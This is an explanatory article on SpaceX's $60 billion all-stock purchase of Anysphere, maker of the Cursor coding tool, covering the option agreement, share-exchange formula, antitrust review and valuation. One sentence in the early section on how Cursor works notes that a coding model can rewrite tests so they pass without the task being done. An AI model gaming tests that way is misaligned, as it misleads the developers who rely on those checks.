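# SpaceX's $60 billion acquisition of Cursor

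## Cursor and SpaceX before the deal

On August 14, 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite internet company, completed its purchase of Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the AI coding tool Cursor. SpaceX paid in its own shares, and the number the sellers received was based on an implied equity value of $60 billion, which the parties agreed for all of Anysphere's shares and share awards. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, reported that the merger took effect the same day and made Anysphere a wholly owned subsidiary.

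Anysphere did business as Cursor, the name of its product, so most accounts of the deal refer to the company as Cursor. The app has been called Grok Build since November 30, 2026.

### What Cursor does

Cursor is a development environment, a program in which software developers write, search, run and test code. Anysphere built it by adding AI features to a copy of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Developers can still type code by hand, but the reason to pay for Cursor is that they can also describe a job in ordinary English and leave much of the work to a language model.

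Suppose a developer at an online shop wants discount codes to expire at midnight in the customer's time zone instead of the server's. The shop's software consists of several thousand files, together called its codebase, and the developer does not remember which of them handle discounts. The developer types the request into Cursor in a sentence or two.

Cursor adds other text to the request, such as the team's standing rules for its code and a list of tools the model may use, and sends everything to a language model, which may well run on another company's servers. The model can only take in and produce text, so its first reply is a request for Cursor to search for the code that handles expiry dates. Cursor searches an index it has already made of the codebase and returns the matching passages. The model then writes changes to, say, three files, and Cursor applies them.

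Next the model generates a command to run the shop's automatic tests in the terminal, the text window from which developers start programs. Two tests fail, one because of a mistake in the new code and the other because it was written on the old assumption about server time. Cursor passes the error messages back, the model corrects the mistake and rewrites the outdated test, and the second run succeeds. The developer then compares the old and new lines and accepts the changes, rejects them or asks for something different. The rewritten test deserves the closest look, since a model that can change the tests can make them pass without completing the task.

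A coding agent is a language model that searches, edits and runs code over many steps to finish a task set in ordinary language. The software around the model, called the agent harness, gives it tools and context, controls what it is allowed to do, and runs each step. In the example, the model chose where to look and what to change, while the harness carried out the searches, edits and commands. Anysphere owned its harness and had developers as customers, but it paid other companies for access to most of the models it used.

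### From code completion to agents

Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Aman Sanger and Arvid Lunnemark founded Anysphere in 2022 while they were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Truell and Sanger knew each other from school in New York. Truell became chief executive and Asif took charge of the product. Lunnemark left in October 2025 to start another company, Integrous Research.

The first version of Cursor came out in 2023, and its main attractions were code completion and a chat window. Code completion guesses the next few lines as the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores them. In its statement on the closing of the deal, Cursor said it had since moved from finishing lines of code to "building AI teammates that you can give real work to". The order of its releases supports that description.

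In November 2024 Anysphere bought Supermaven, a startup that specialized in code completion. During 2025 its emphasis shifted to agents. Anysphere brought its agents to the web and to phones at the end of June, and to the command line in August. In July it launched Bugbot, which checks pull requests (proposed code changes that await a colleague's approval) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Cursor 2.0, released in October, let a developer run several agents at once, each on a remote machine or in its own working copy of the project, so that they would not overwrite each other's edits. In December Anysphere agreed to buy Graphite, a New York startup that makes tools for code review. The purchase fit the shift to agents, because developers spend more of their day checking code when agents write more of it.

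Agents also made the cost of serving a request vary much more. A completion needs one short answer from a model, while the discount task above needed at least half a dozen exchanges and a harder one could need hundreds, with more text to process as the work goes on. This made the request a poor unit for pricing, and in July 2025 Anysphere replaced the 500-request allowance in its $20-a-month Pro plan with metered use. Customers complained that the company had explained the change badly, and it apologized and refunded unexpected charges.

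### Suppliers that were also competitors

Cursor's users could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI. Relying on outside models was close to unavoidable at first, because training a leading model costs far more than a young company can usually spend. Renting models also let Anysphere offer each improvement soon after a lab released it. Because Anysphere rented from several suppliers, developers could pick a cheaper model for routine work and a stronger one for hard problems, and no single supplier could shut down the product by raising its prices or withdrawing its models.

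Cursor's model suppliers also competed with it for customers. Anthropic sells its own coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI sells Codex. The investor Tunguz, writing about the April agreement between SpaceX and Cursor, said that Cursor had millions of developers but depended for its models on companies with competing products, which squeezed its margins. Such a supplier sets the price of Anysphere's largest input and can sell a competing product for less.

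OpenAI had the most complicated relationship with Anysphere. Its startup fund led Anysphere's $8 million seed round, announced in 2023. OpenAI considered buying Anysphere before turning to Windsurf, a rival coding tool, in 2025. It also joined the November 2025 funding round, which valued Anysphere at $29.3 billion. Meanwhile, it was selling models to Anysphere under a contract. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* showed that OpenAI could wind down this contract after a notice period. Anysphere's own Composer models, the first of which came out with Cursor 2.0, gave it an alternative, though Cursor continued to offer models from other companies.

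### How a rocket company came to own an AI laboratory

SpaceX was founded in 2002 and became known for reusable rockets and Starlink, its satellite internet service. Musk started xAI as a separate company with eleven researchers in March 2023, and it released the chatbot Grok that November. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus, xAI acquired X Holdings, the owner of the social network X (formerly Twitter), effective March 28, 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI's parent company effective February 2, 2026. Musk controlled both companies in each deal, so SpaceX recast its past accounts as though the companies had always been combined.

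The second merger was also paid for in shares. Fortune (2026) put the reported value of the combined company at $1.25 trillion, including $250 billion for xAI. SpaceX and xAI were both private, and Musk was chief executive of both, so these figures are a weaker guide to what an outside buyer would have paid than a stock market value would be.

Musk said he was merging xAI into SpaceX to put some AI data centers, which need enormous amounts of electricity, in orbit. That would take a great many rocket launches. AFP's *Musk merges xAI into SpaceX in bid to build space data centers* (2026) quoted his list of the strengths he expected the merged company to combine, which did not include coding tools: AI, rockets, internet from space, direct links to mobile phones, and X as a source of real-time information.

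With xAI, SpaceX acquired Grok, X and Colossus, a very large group of data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. The business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. About half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026, and by the end of March none of the eleven researchers who had started the company with Musk remained.

By Tunguz's figures, xAI's weekly volume, a measure of how much work its models were doing, had fallen 90% from its peak by April 2026, and Anthropic was processing more than a hundred times as much. Tunguz said Cursor had the opposite problem. xAI was losing users despite having its own models and the computers to train them, while Cursor had users but was renting its models. This contrast is perhaps a little too simple, since Cursor had begun to train its own models, but it does explain why a company with Colossus would be interested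 in a code editor.

SpaceX's AI division has changed its name twice since the merger. Musk said in May 2026 that xAI would stop being a separate company, and on July 6 it became SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). President Trump later began to press for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and on October 4 a user of X asked Musk whether SpaceXAI might become SpaceXSI. Musk agreed, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), and the division adopted the new name over the following weeks. Accounts of earlier events sometimes use the later names. Cursor's August statement, for example, refers to a partnership with SpaceXAI in April, when the division was still called xAI.

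### The stock market listing

SpaceX went public between the April agreement and the purchase. It sold shares at $135 each in the offering, and they began trading on Nasdaq under the symbol SPCX on June 12, 2026.

The amount raised in SpaceX's initial public offering is given as either $75 billion or $85.7 billion, depending on whether the figure includes the extra shares bought by the underwriters, the banks that place the shares with investors. The lower figure covers the 555.6 million shares of the basic offering. The underwriters also had a greenshoe, a standard option in large American listings, which let them buy up to 83,333,333 more shares at the same price within 30 days. They used all of it, and Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026) gave both totals. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial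 Public Offering* (2026) put the final gross proceeds at approximately $85.7 billion, from 638,888,888 shares.

That many shares at $135 each come to $86.25 billion, about half a billion more than the gross proceeds SpaceX announced. The banks' fees might account for the gap, although "gross" proceeds would normally mean the sum before fees. SpaceX did not explain the difference, which does not affect the Cursor deal.

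Musk kept control of SpaceX after the listing. The company has Class A shares, which carry one vote each and trade on the exchange, and Class B shares, which carry ten. In its June prospectus, SpaceX calculated that Musk would hold about 82.3% of the votes if the banks exercised their option in full, which they did. SpaceX could therefore issue many new Class A shares, for example to pay for an acquisition, without threatening Musk's control. The listing also gave these shares a market price, and a seller who accepted them as payment could sell them for cash, subject to any resale restrictions. On June 16, the day after the offering closed, SpaceX announced that it would buy Anysphere with Class A shares.

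## The April 2026 agreement: buy for $60 billion or pay $10 billion

SpaceX announced its agreement with Cursor on April 21, 2026, in a 72-word post on X. The agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later that year. If it did not buy the company, it would pay $10 billion for their joint work. In *SpaceX x Cursor*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, Granda (2026) pointed out that SpaceX had not said whether the agreement was binding or whether other bidders could still come forward. TechCrunch's *SpaceX is working with Cursor and has an option to buy* added that SpaceX had not said whether it could pay in shares. SpaceX answered most of these questions in its later filings for its stock market listing and the purchase.

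### Two contracts and two fees

In its June prospectus, SpaceX described a compute agreement and an option agreement it had made with Cursor in April. Under the compute agreement, SpaceX would let Cursor use clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. The companies would also work together to improve existing models, including Grok, and possibly develop new ones. Cursor brought its engineers and its data on how developers work with a coding tool, and SpaceX expected to use that data in training.

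The option agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor at an implied equity value of $60 billion. If SpaceX bought Cursor after going public, it would pay in Class A shares, valued at an average of recent market prices.

The $10 billion combined a $1.5 billion termination fee, set in the option agreement, with an $8.5 billion deferred services fee, set in the compute agreement, so published figures for the cost of withdrawing differ. In May, Fortune (2026) gave only the $1.5 billion, while Bloomberg's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) called the whole $10 billion a breakup fee. Cursor would be entitled to both fees if SpaceX chose to terminate the option agreement, or if Cursor terminated it because SpaceX had committed a material breach and failed to fix it after notice. SpaceX could pay in Class A shares before completing its public offering, but would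 have to pay in cash afterward.

Some early accounts treated the $10 billion as certain. Nusca (2026), in *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor*, described the deal as a $10 billion collaboration that might lead to a purchase, and The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B* predicted that the money would be "near-term cash". Under the prospectus terms, SpaceX would owe the fees only if the option agreement ended in one of the two ways above. A purchase would therefore replace the $10 billion payment, so SpaceX would not pay a combined $70 billion.

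SpaceX was supplying the computers but would owe Cursor a services fee, most likely for Cursor's part in improving SpaceX's models, since SpaceX had described the $10 billion in April as payment for joint work. Granda assumed that Cursor would get its computing time at cost or below. That time had a market price, as Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, after an initial period at a lower rate, for capacity that included about 325,000 GPUs.

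SpaceX had said only that it could buy Cursor "later this year", which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) took to mean by the end of December. *Here Are SpaceX’s Most Important Deadlines From Its S-1 Filing* (2026) put the deadline at the end of October. SpaceX exercised the option in June, before either date.

In its summary of the agreements, SpaceX did not specify who would keep any models the companies had developed together if it did not buy Cursor. It was more specific about its contract with Anthropic, under which Anthropic retains ownership of its own models and data.

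### What each company wanted

In its April statement, Cursor explained that it wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". It had released Composer, its first coding model for agents, less than six months earlier. For the next version, it used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. For Composer 2, it added further general training. Cursor wrote that each increase in computing had produced a noticeably more capable model, and that it would now use Colossus to continue increasing its training.

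Cursor had reason to present the sale of an option on itself as a technical partnership, and its statement mentioned neither the option nor the $60 billion. But the shortage seems to have been real. According to The Next Web, the week before the announcement Cursor had begun renting tens of thousands of chips from xAI to train its latest model.

SpaceX explained its reasons in the prospectus, calling Cursor "a compelling extension" of its plan to own the computers, the models and the applications. It was interested in coding partly because developers who use Cursor leave a record of what they asked for, how they corrected the result and how they organized their software. Much of this material can also be checked. If a model changes when a discount code expires, the shop's automatic tests can show whether the change works, while no comparable test exists for a good essay. SpaceX expected the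 data to improve Grok. It also wanted developers to use its models in their daily work, which would bring in more users and create steady demand for computing at its data centers.

Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) described the agreement as part of an effort to catch up in AI coding tools, though SpaceX itself did not write that it was behind its competitors. Granda went further and called the agreement a clear admission that xAI was well behind the leading labs, arguing that a company with competitive models would not pay $10 billion or more for an outside team to train coding models on the company's computers. This conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a lab with excellent models might still pay for a product that businesses already use. But xAI also lacked such a product. Tunguz divided the coding market into computing, models and distribution,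 and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each owned all three.

Cursor's users and xAI's computers complemented each other, but, as TechCrunch observed, neither company had a model of its own that matched the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies formed the partnership expecting that Cursor's data and SpaceX's computers would together produce one.

### The funding round Cursor gave up

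In April, Cursor was also in talks to raise $2 billion from investors at a valuation of about $50 billion. *How SpaceX preempted a $2B fundraise with a $60B buyout offer* (2026) reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Cursor had been on track to close the round that week until a few hours before SpaceX's announcement. Cursor had apparently negotiated with SpaceX and the investors at the same time. It then dropped the round because of the SpaceX deal, according to SiliconANGLE, which cited Bloomberg.

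The funding round would have brought in cash at once, whereas the fees from SpaceX would come later or not at all. Cursor had enough cash to wait. Fortune, citing SpaceX's first public filing, reported that Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of its fiscal year and about $550 million in liabilities. Cursor also needed less of investors' money for computing, because SpaceX would provide much of what it wanted.

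For Cursor's existing shareholders, both outcomes looked better than the funding round. A sale would value their company at $60 billion instead of about $50 billion. If SpaceX decided not to buy after its listing, Cursor would receive five times as much cash as it had hoped to raise, without issuing any shares. But the shareholders gave up the chance of a higher price. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* noted that the later merger agreement referred to an "exclusive call option". If Cursor's value had risen to $90 billion over the summer, SpaceX could still have bought it for $60 billion.

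### The agreement as an option

A call option is a right to buy something at a fixed price within a set period. Usually the holder pays for the option at the start and can let it lapse without paying more. SpaceX's option was unusual because SpaceX would owe the main charge if it decided not to buy.

Leaving aside the joint work, if SpaceX's managers valued Cursor at $55 billion, buying it for $60 billion would lose $5 billion, while declining would cost $10 billion. Buying would be the better choice, even though they would be paying more than they thought Cursor was worth. If they valued it at $40 billion, declining would be better, because buying would lose $20 billion and declining would still cost only $10 billion.

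| Value of Cursor to SpaceX | Gain or loss from buying | Gain or loss from declining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | −$20 billion | −$10 billion | Decline |
| $50 billion | −$10 billion | −$10 billion | No difference |
| $55 billion | −$5 billion | −$10 billion | Buy |
| $70 billion | +$10 billion | −$10 billion | Buy |

Buying Cursor would cost SpaceX $60 billion and not buying it would cost $10 billion, so buying was better if Cursor was worth more than $50 billion to SpaceX. SpaceX was in the same position as a buyer who has paid a nonrefundable $10 billion and can have the company for another $50 billion.

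Investors had been ready to value Cursor at roughly that amount in April. If they were right, SpaceX would break even before counting any benefit to Grok or its own data centers. Tully (2026) also thought the purchase highly likely because cancelling would cost $10 billion (*A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing*).

The example assumes that SpaceX would have owed $10 billion if it did not buy Cursor. The April post and the prospectus both suggest this. The post gave a purchase and a payment as the two possible outcomes, and in the prospectus SpaceX described a right to buy Cursor "or pay a fee". But SpaceX also listed termination by either company as the trigger for the fees, and did not explain what would happen if it let the option expire. If expiry was free, SpaceX should have bought Cursor only if it was worth more than $60 billion. If SpaceX owed only the $1.5 billion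 termination fee, the break-even value was $58.5 billion.

A less plausible assumption is that the joint work is worth the same to SpaceX whether or not it buys Cursor. An owner can use everything Cursor learns and keep it from competitors. Suppose the joint models and data are worth $5 billion to SpaceX if it owns Cursor, but $2 billion if Cursor stays independent. The break-even value then falls by the $3 billion difference, to $47 billion. It falls further if an independent Cursor would be a dangerous competitor, and Granda expected the $10 billion to strengthen Cursor considerably against GitHub and the leading labs.

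The sums also treat $60 billion in shares as equivalent to $60 billion in cash. After the listing, SpaceX would buy with new shares but pay the fees in cash. If its managers believed that a share trading at $125 was really worth $100, then $60 billion in shares would, in their view, cost existing shareholders about $48 billion, and buying would be worthwhile if Cursor was worth more than $38 billion. If they thought the shares were undervalued, the break-even value would rise instead. Tully suggested that the shares could be "vastly overvalued", but the managers' own view is not public.

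### Why SpaceX bought days after its listing

SpaceX exercised the option on June 16, two trading days after its Nasdaq debut. In May, people familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that SpaceX would go ahead 30 days after its shares began trading.

SpaceX gave its reasons for wanting Cursor in the prospectus, but its summary of the deal did not explain why it took an option first. The terms show two ways the listing mattered. It gave SpaceX shares with a market price to pay with, so the two sides did not have to negotiate the value of a private SpaceX. It also meant that walking away would now take $10 billion in cash, more than a tenth of what SpaceX had just raised. Tully noticed that SpaceX had amended the prospectus on June 1 to warn that it "may issue a significant amount of equity" in future transactions. The warning applied to Cursor as much as to a merger with Tesla, which many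 observers thought it hinted at.

Commentators have put more emphasis on the rise in SpaceX's share price. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that it had transformed the economics of the deal for Musk, and Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* calculated that the price of Cursor fell from about 5% of SpaceX's value in April to about 2% when SpaceX exercised the option. SpaceX benefited from waiting, but this is weaker evidence that it waited for that reason. It could not have known in April that investors would value it so highly, and if its share price had fallen, it would have needed more shares to buy Cursor.

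Granda saw the option as a hedge on the training, with SpaceX buying Cursor if it produced a first-rate coding model on Colossus and otherwise paying the $10 billion and leaving. The terms in the prospectus included no such test, though SpaceX was free to apply one. Bloomberg reported the plan to buy only four weeks after the announcement, which suggests SpaceX did not wait long for results.

Granda also suggested that the uncertain timing would let SpaceX leave details about Cursor out of its prospectus. This proved mostly wrong, since SpaceX described the agreements there and disclosed figures from Cursor's balance sheet.

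The option was exclusive, so it also kept other buyers away while SpaceX prepared its listing, though SpaceX has not confirmed that this was a reason for it. OpenAI had considered buying Cursor before, and Nusca thought SpaceX was wise to act in April, given how fast Cursor's valuation was rising. Cursor presented the agreement in April as a partnership on model training, but in August, after the sale was complete, it called the agreement the start of "the acquisition process".

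## How SpaceX paid with shares

SpaceX bought Anysphere with newly issued Class A shares. The companies had agreed on the $60 billion price in April, but the number of shares depended on SpaceX's average share price in the days before closing, so it wasn't final until trading ended the day before the purchase. When they signed the merger agreement on June 16, 2026, a share cost about $200. The average before closing was more than a third lower, so SpaceX needed far more shares than it would have in June.

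### The merger step by step

American listed companies report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission on Form 8-K. SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026) of June 16 included the merger agreement, and a second one on August 14 reported that the merger had closed.

SpaceX made the purchase through X67 Inc., a subsidiary it had created solely for this deal. At closing, X67 merged into Anysphere and ceased to exist. SpaceX's stake in X67 became 1,000 new Anysphere shares, while the old Anysphere shares became rights to receive SpaceX shares. That left SpaceX as Anysphere's only owner.

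Lawyers call this a reverse triangular merger. Its main advantage is that the purchased company survives as the same legal entity, so it keeps its contracts and debts. It offers less protection against change-of-control clauses, which let one party end or revise a contract when the other is sold.

Anysphere had 48 hours after signing to deliver written consent from holders of a majority of its votes. This was probably a formality, since it had promised in April to get its main shareholders' support. SpaceX's shareholders did not need to vote. Under Delaware law, an Anysphere shareholder who thought the price too low could refuse the SpaceX shares and ask a court to set a fair value.

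Common and preferred shares converted at the same rate. Startup investors usually hold preferred shares, which often let them get their money back first if the company sells for a low price. In April, preferred shares made up about 48% of Anysphere's issued stock.

Few holders would be owed a whole number of SpaceX shares. The financial institution that handled the exchange had to combine the leftover fractions into whole shares, sell them on the market and divide the proceeds among the holders. Even this small amount of cash therefore came from other investors, not SpaceX.

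The companies also designed the merger to qualify as a "reorganization" under US tax law. Shareholders in such a deal generally owe no tax on their gains until they sell the new shares. This was a considerable advantage over cash for a founder whose Anysphere shares had cost almost nothing.

### Turning $60 billion into a number of shares

The agreement set the exchange rate in two steps. The first step divided $60 billion by the number of Anysphere shares, including those that employees might still receive through options and restricted stock units. A restricted stock unit is a company's promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met, usually a period of employment. In April Anysphere had about 40.2 million issued shares, 5.1 million options and up to 1.8 million units, or 47.1 million in all, which made each share worth about $1,275.

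The second step was to divide this value by the price of a SpaceX share. At $127.50, for example, each Anysphere share would convert into ten SpaceX shares.

The companies priced SpaceX's stock at its average closing price over the seven trading days before the merger closed, weighted by each day's trading volume. For example, if the stock closed at $120 on a day when 50 million shares traded and at $130 on a day when 100 million did, the weighted average would be about $126.67, compared with a simple average of $125. Using seven days reduced the effect of any one unusual day on the price. If SpaceX had still been private when it signed, the companies would have used its latest quarterly valuation instead.

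The number of Anysphere shares affected how its holders divided the payment, but not the total. SpaceX's total commitment was simply $60 billion divided by its own share price:

| Time in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Shares needed for $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Public offering, June | $135 | 444 million |
| Merger announcement, June 16 | about $201 | 299 million |
| June peak | $211 | 284 million |
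| Late July low | about $105 | 571 million |
| After second-quarter results, August 4 | about $116 | 517 million |

Barchart reported the June 16 price from premarket trading. Fortune (2026) gave the $211 peak and wrote in early August that the shares had since fallen by roughly half. The last two prices are based on XTB, which put the after-hours price on August 4 at about $116, around 10% above the late-July lows.

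SpaceX's share price in June had no effect on the number of shares it issued for Cursor. By late July, the purchase would have required almost twice as many shares as when the price peaked. Commentators had argued in June that the rise in the share price made Cursor much cheaper for SpaceX, which would have been true if the deal had closed that month.

Since the merger closed on Friday, August 14, the pricing period ran from August 5 to August 13. It began the day after SpaceX's first earnings report as a public company. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) found that second-quarter revenue beat analysts' expectations by 14.6%, but that analysts sharply raised their forecasts of SpaceX's capital spending. The shares dropped more than 7% in after-hours trading.

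On August 6, more than 900 million shares came out of lock-up, a period in which some early shareholders had agreed not to sell. This more than doubled the number of shares available for trading, according to Condon (2026). Heavy selling would have lowered the average price and given Anysphere's holders more shares, but the price seems to have recovered. On August 17, the first trading day after closing, Benzinga's *SpaceX Stock Jumps After Multibillion-Dollar Stakes Revealed* (2026) reported that it was above the $135 offering price.

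SpaceX had limited ability to choose a favorable week. Unless both sides agreed otherwise, they had to close within four business days of meeting the last conditions, which included antitrust clearance. So at least three of the seven pricing days would fall before the day they met those conditions.

### Who bore the risk

Until the pricing period began, SpaceX's existing shareholders bore the risk of a fall in its share price, because a lower price meant that SpaceX would issue more shares and dilute their ownership. Anysphere's holders would receive the same value whether the price rose or fell, so they gave up any gain from a rise, which would have let SpaceX buy Anysphere with fewer shares.

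If the companies had instead agreed on a fixed number of shares at $201 each, SpaceX would have issued about 299 million, worth only about $39 billion by closing. The formula protected Anysphere's holders from that loss of about $21 billion. It had no collar, a limit that some mergers set on how far the number of shares can move, so if the price had fallen to $60, SpaceX would have had to issue a billion shares. Anysphere could have withdrawn if SpaceX's business had suffered certain kinds of serious harm, but a fall in the share price did not count by itself.

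Over the seven pricing days, the risk of changes in SpaceX's share price passed gradually to Anysphere's holders. Each day's closing price became a fixed part of the average, while the value of the shares they would receive kept changing. This worked in their favor because the price was rising. After the deal closed, they gained or lost like any other SpaceX shareholder.

### The closing figures

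Nordqvist reported the share counts from SpaceX's August 14 filing. Anysphere's common and preferred stock became rights to 389,289,254 SpaceX shares. Its vested restricted stock units, whose conditions employees had already met, became rights to another 1,752,426 before tax withholding. SpaceX also converted Anysphere's unvested units into about 29.1 million SpaceX units, and its options into about 44.4 million SpaceX options. Barchart's *How to Play SpaceX Stock After the Elon Musk-Led Company Just Closed* also reported that Anysphere's shareholders received 389.29 million shares.

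At $129, a price within the range of that week's trading, 389 million shares were worth only about $50 billion. The $60 billion covered the awards as well. Adding all four groups gives about 464.5 million shares, and dividing $60 billion by that number gives a price of about $129.16:

| What Anysphere's holders had | SpaceX shares or awards | Value at $129.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Common and preferred shares | 389,289,254 | $50.3 billion |
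| Vested restricted stock units | 1,752,426 | $0.2 billion |
| Unvested restricted stock units | about 29.1 million | $3.8 billion |
| Options, before exercise costs | about 44.4 million | $5.7 billion |
| Total | about 464.5 million | $60.0 billion |

This price is an estimate that assumes the 389 million shares include employees' restricted shares, which already exist but can be lost if the employee leaves early. The merger agreement treats restricted shares as issued stock, so this is the natural reading of the figure. If SpaceX counted them separately, the price was probably closer to $123.

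The options make the real value of the payment somewhat less than $60 billion. To turn an option into a share, an employee must pay a set amount, called the exercise price. If an Anysphere share was worth $1,275, an option to buy one for $100 was worth $1,175 when used immediately, but the formula counted it as a full share. The agreement expressly ruled out adding the options' total exercise price to the $60 billion before dividing, so every Anysphere holder received slightly less than if it had been added.

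The options kept their value when they were converted. At ten SpaceX shares for each Anysphere share, the option in the example would become an option on ten SpaceX shares at $10 each, and the employee would still pay $100 for stock worth $1,275. Options and unvested units kept their vesting schedules, so employees still had to stay to earn them.

Anysphere seems to have granted many new units between April and August. The units in the August filing correspond to about 3 million Anysphere units, at roughly ten SpaceX shares per Anysphere unit, compared with at most 1.8 million in April. Because the $60 billion price was fixed, SpaceX didn't have to issue extra shares for these grants, but they reduced the portion of the price that went to Anysphere's other holders. After June 16, Anysphere generally needed SpaceX's consent to make new grants.

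### What the purchase cost SpaceX's shareholders

SpaceX had 13.18 billion Class A and Class B shares on July 28. The 391 million shares for Anysphere's stock and vested units equaled about 3% of that total. Issuing new shares dilutes existing shareholders, meaning they own a smaller percentage of the company. An investor who owned 1% of SpaceX before the merger would have owned about 0.97% afterward.

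If employees received every share under the converted awards, the total would rise to about 3.5% of the July count. The actual figure will probably be lower because some employees will leave before their awards vest. Employees who exercise options will also pay SpaceX for the shares, which offsets part of the cost.

Later share counts are consistent with these figures. SpaceX had 13.58 billion shares on October 15, about 400 million more than in July, according to its third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). The purchase accounts for nearly all the increase.

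The purchase had even less effect on control than on ownership. Anysphere's holders received nearly 3% of SpaceX's shares but only about 0.6% of the votes, because each of Musk's Class B shares carries ten times as many votes as each share they received.

SpaceX could have paid cash. It had $100 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, after its public offering and a $25 billion bond sale. But it had also spent $18.4 billion on capital projects in a single quarter, much of it on AI, and $60 billion would cover more than nine months of spending at that rate. Paying in shares left that money available for data centers and rockets, but gave Anysphere's holders a permanent claim on SpaceX's future profits.

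Whether this was a good bargain depends on what a SpaceX share is worth. Morningstar's *SpaceX*, a stock note on the planned purchase, described the dilution as sizable but the deal as "more or less value-neutral", because Morningstar expected Cursor to bring in more revenue from businesses. Morningstar estimated the fair value of a SpaceX share at $62, well below the market price. If that estimate was right, the shares and awards SpaceX paid for Cursor were worth less than $29 billion.

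On the same estimate, though, the fall in the share price cost SpaceX money. At the June 16 price, it would have given up shares with a fair value of about $18.5 billion. The more overvalued a company's shares are, the less value it gives up by paying with them, and by August much of that advantage had gone.

### The antitrust review

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait before closing, usually for 30 days. If officials are concerned about competition, they can issue a second request for information, which often adds months.

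SpaceX and Anysphere agreed to file their notification within 20 business days of signing, or by about mid-July. They also needed clearance in other countries listed in an unpublished schedule. SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (2026) reported on August 13 that the regulatory process was complete. Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy* (2026) described the clearances as on schedule.

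The deal closed 59 days after signing. That was enough time for an ordinary 30-day antitrust review but left little room for a second request for information, so the American agencies probably did not open an in-depth investigation. The companies had allowed much more time. Their first deadline for closing was 270 days after signing, in March 2027, and two possible extensions for antitrust delays could have moved it to September 2027.

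SpaceX also took on much of the risk that regulators would block the purchase. If the merger failed only for antitrust reasons, SpaceX would owe Anysphere $4 billion in cash. If Anysphere ended the agreement because SpaceX had broken it or failed to close on time, SpaceX would owe $10 billion. The companies would divide either sum between a termination fee and a services fee in the same proportions as in April. SpaceX owed neither sum once the merger closed.

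### Selling the shares, and what they are worth

Anysphere's shareholders could not immediately resell their new SpaceX stock because SpaceX had not registered the shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It issued them under an exemption for transactions that do not involve a public offering. Holders can usually resell such shares after six months under the Commission's Rule 144, which here would be mid-February 2027. The merger agreement also referred to a resale registration statement, a filing that could let them sell sooner.

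The recipients were also subject to a separate lock-up. The letter of transmittal, the form shareholders completed to claim their SpaceX stock, set its length. During the lock-up, SpaceX did not have to remove the electronic markings that prevented a transfer, even if Rule 144 would have allowed a sale.

Employees with unvested awards may have been able to sell some shares earlier than the investors. SpaceX agreed to register the shares underlying their converted units and options as soon as practicable after closing, so employees would not have to wait six months to sell them. The awards still had to vest first.

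These limits mattered because the share price kept swinging. Around mid-October, SpaceX was at $156.76, according to Google, which made the 389 million shares worth about $61 billion. That was 21% more than when the deal closed, but holders who still could not sell had only a paper gain.

SpaceX's stock fell 7.7% on November 20 and closed at $127.79, according to Benzinga. At that price, the shares issued for Anysphere's stock were worth about $49.7 billion, roughly 1% less than when the acquisition closed.

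## The price against Cursor's revenue and other technology acquisitions

The $60 billion price was 150 times Cursor's valuation in mid-2024. Relative to revenue, though, SpaceX paid less than investors had in any of the previous three funding rounds, because Cursor's revenue had grown faster than its valuation since late 2024. But Cursor kept very little of that revenue after paying for AI models, which makes the price harder to judge from sales alone.

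### Two years of valuations

A private company has no daily share price, so its valuation comes from what investors pay in funding rounds. In mid-2024 investors paid $60 million for about 15% of Cursor, valuing it at $400 million. It then raised $3.3 billion in three more rounds by the end of 2025, according to Fortune. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B* put the total raised since 2022 at $3.38 billion.

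Startups usually compare these valuations with annualized revenue, which Au Yeung (2025) described as a projection of the next 12 months' revenue based on recent sales. If a company sells $100 million of subscriptions in June, its annualized revenue is $1.2 billion, even if it sold only $600 million over the past year.

The revenue figures below come mainly from Sacra, which tracks private companies, and from a list of milestones in The AI Corner's *SpaceX just offered $60 billion for Cursor*.

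| Date | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | $400 million | between $1 million and $65 million | at least 6 |
| Late 2024 | about $2.5 billion | $65 million | 38 |
| June 2025 | $9.9 billion | $500 million | 20 |
| November 2025 | $29.3 billion | $1 billion | 29 |
| April 2026, abandoned round | about $50 billion | $2.7 billion | 19 |
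| June 2026, SpaceX purchase | $60 billion | about $4 billion | 15 |

Investors pay a high multiple when they expect revenue to grow quickly. Those who paid 29 times revenue in November 2025 were right about the growth, since revenue roughly quadrupled in seven months.
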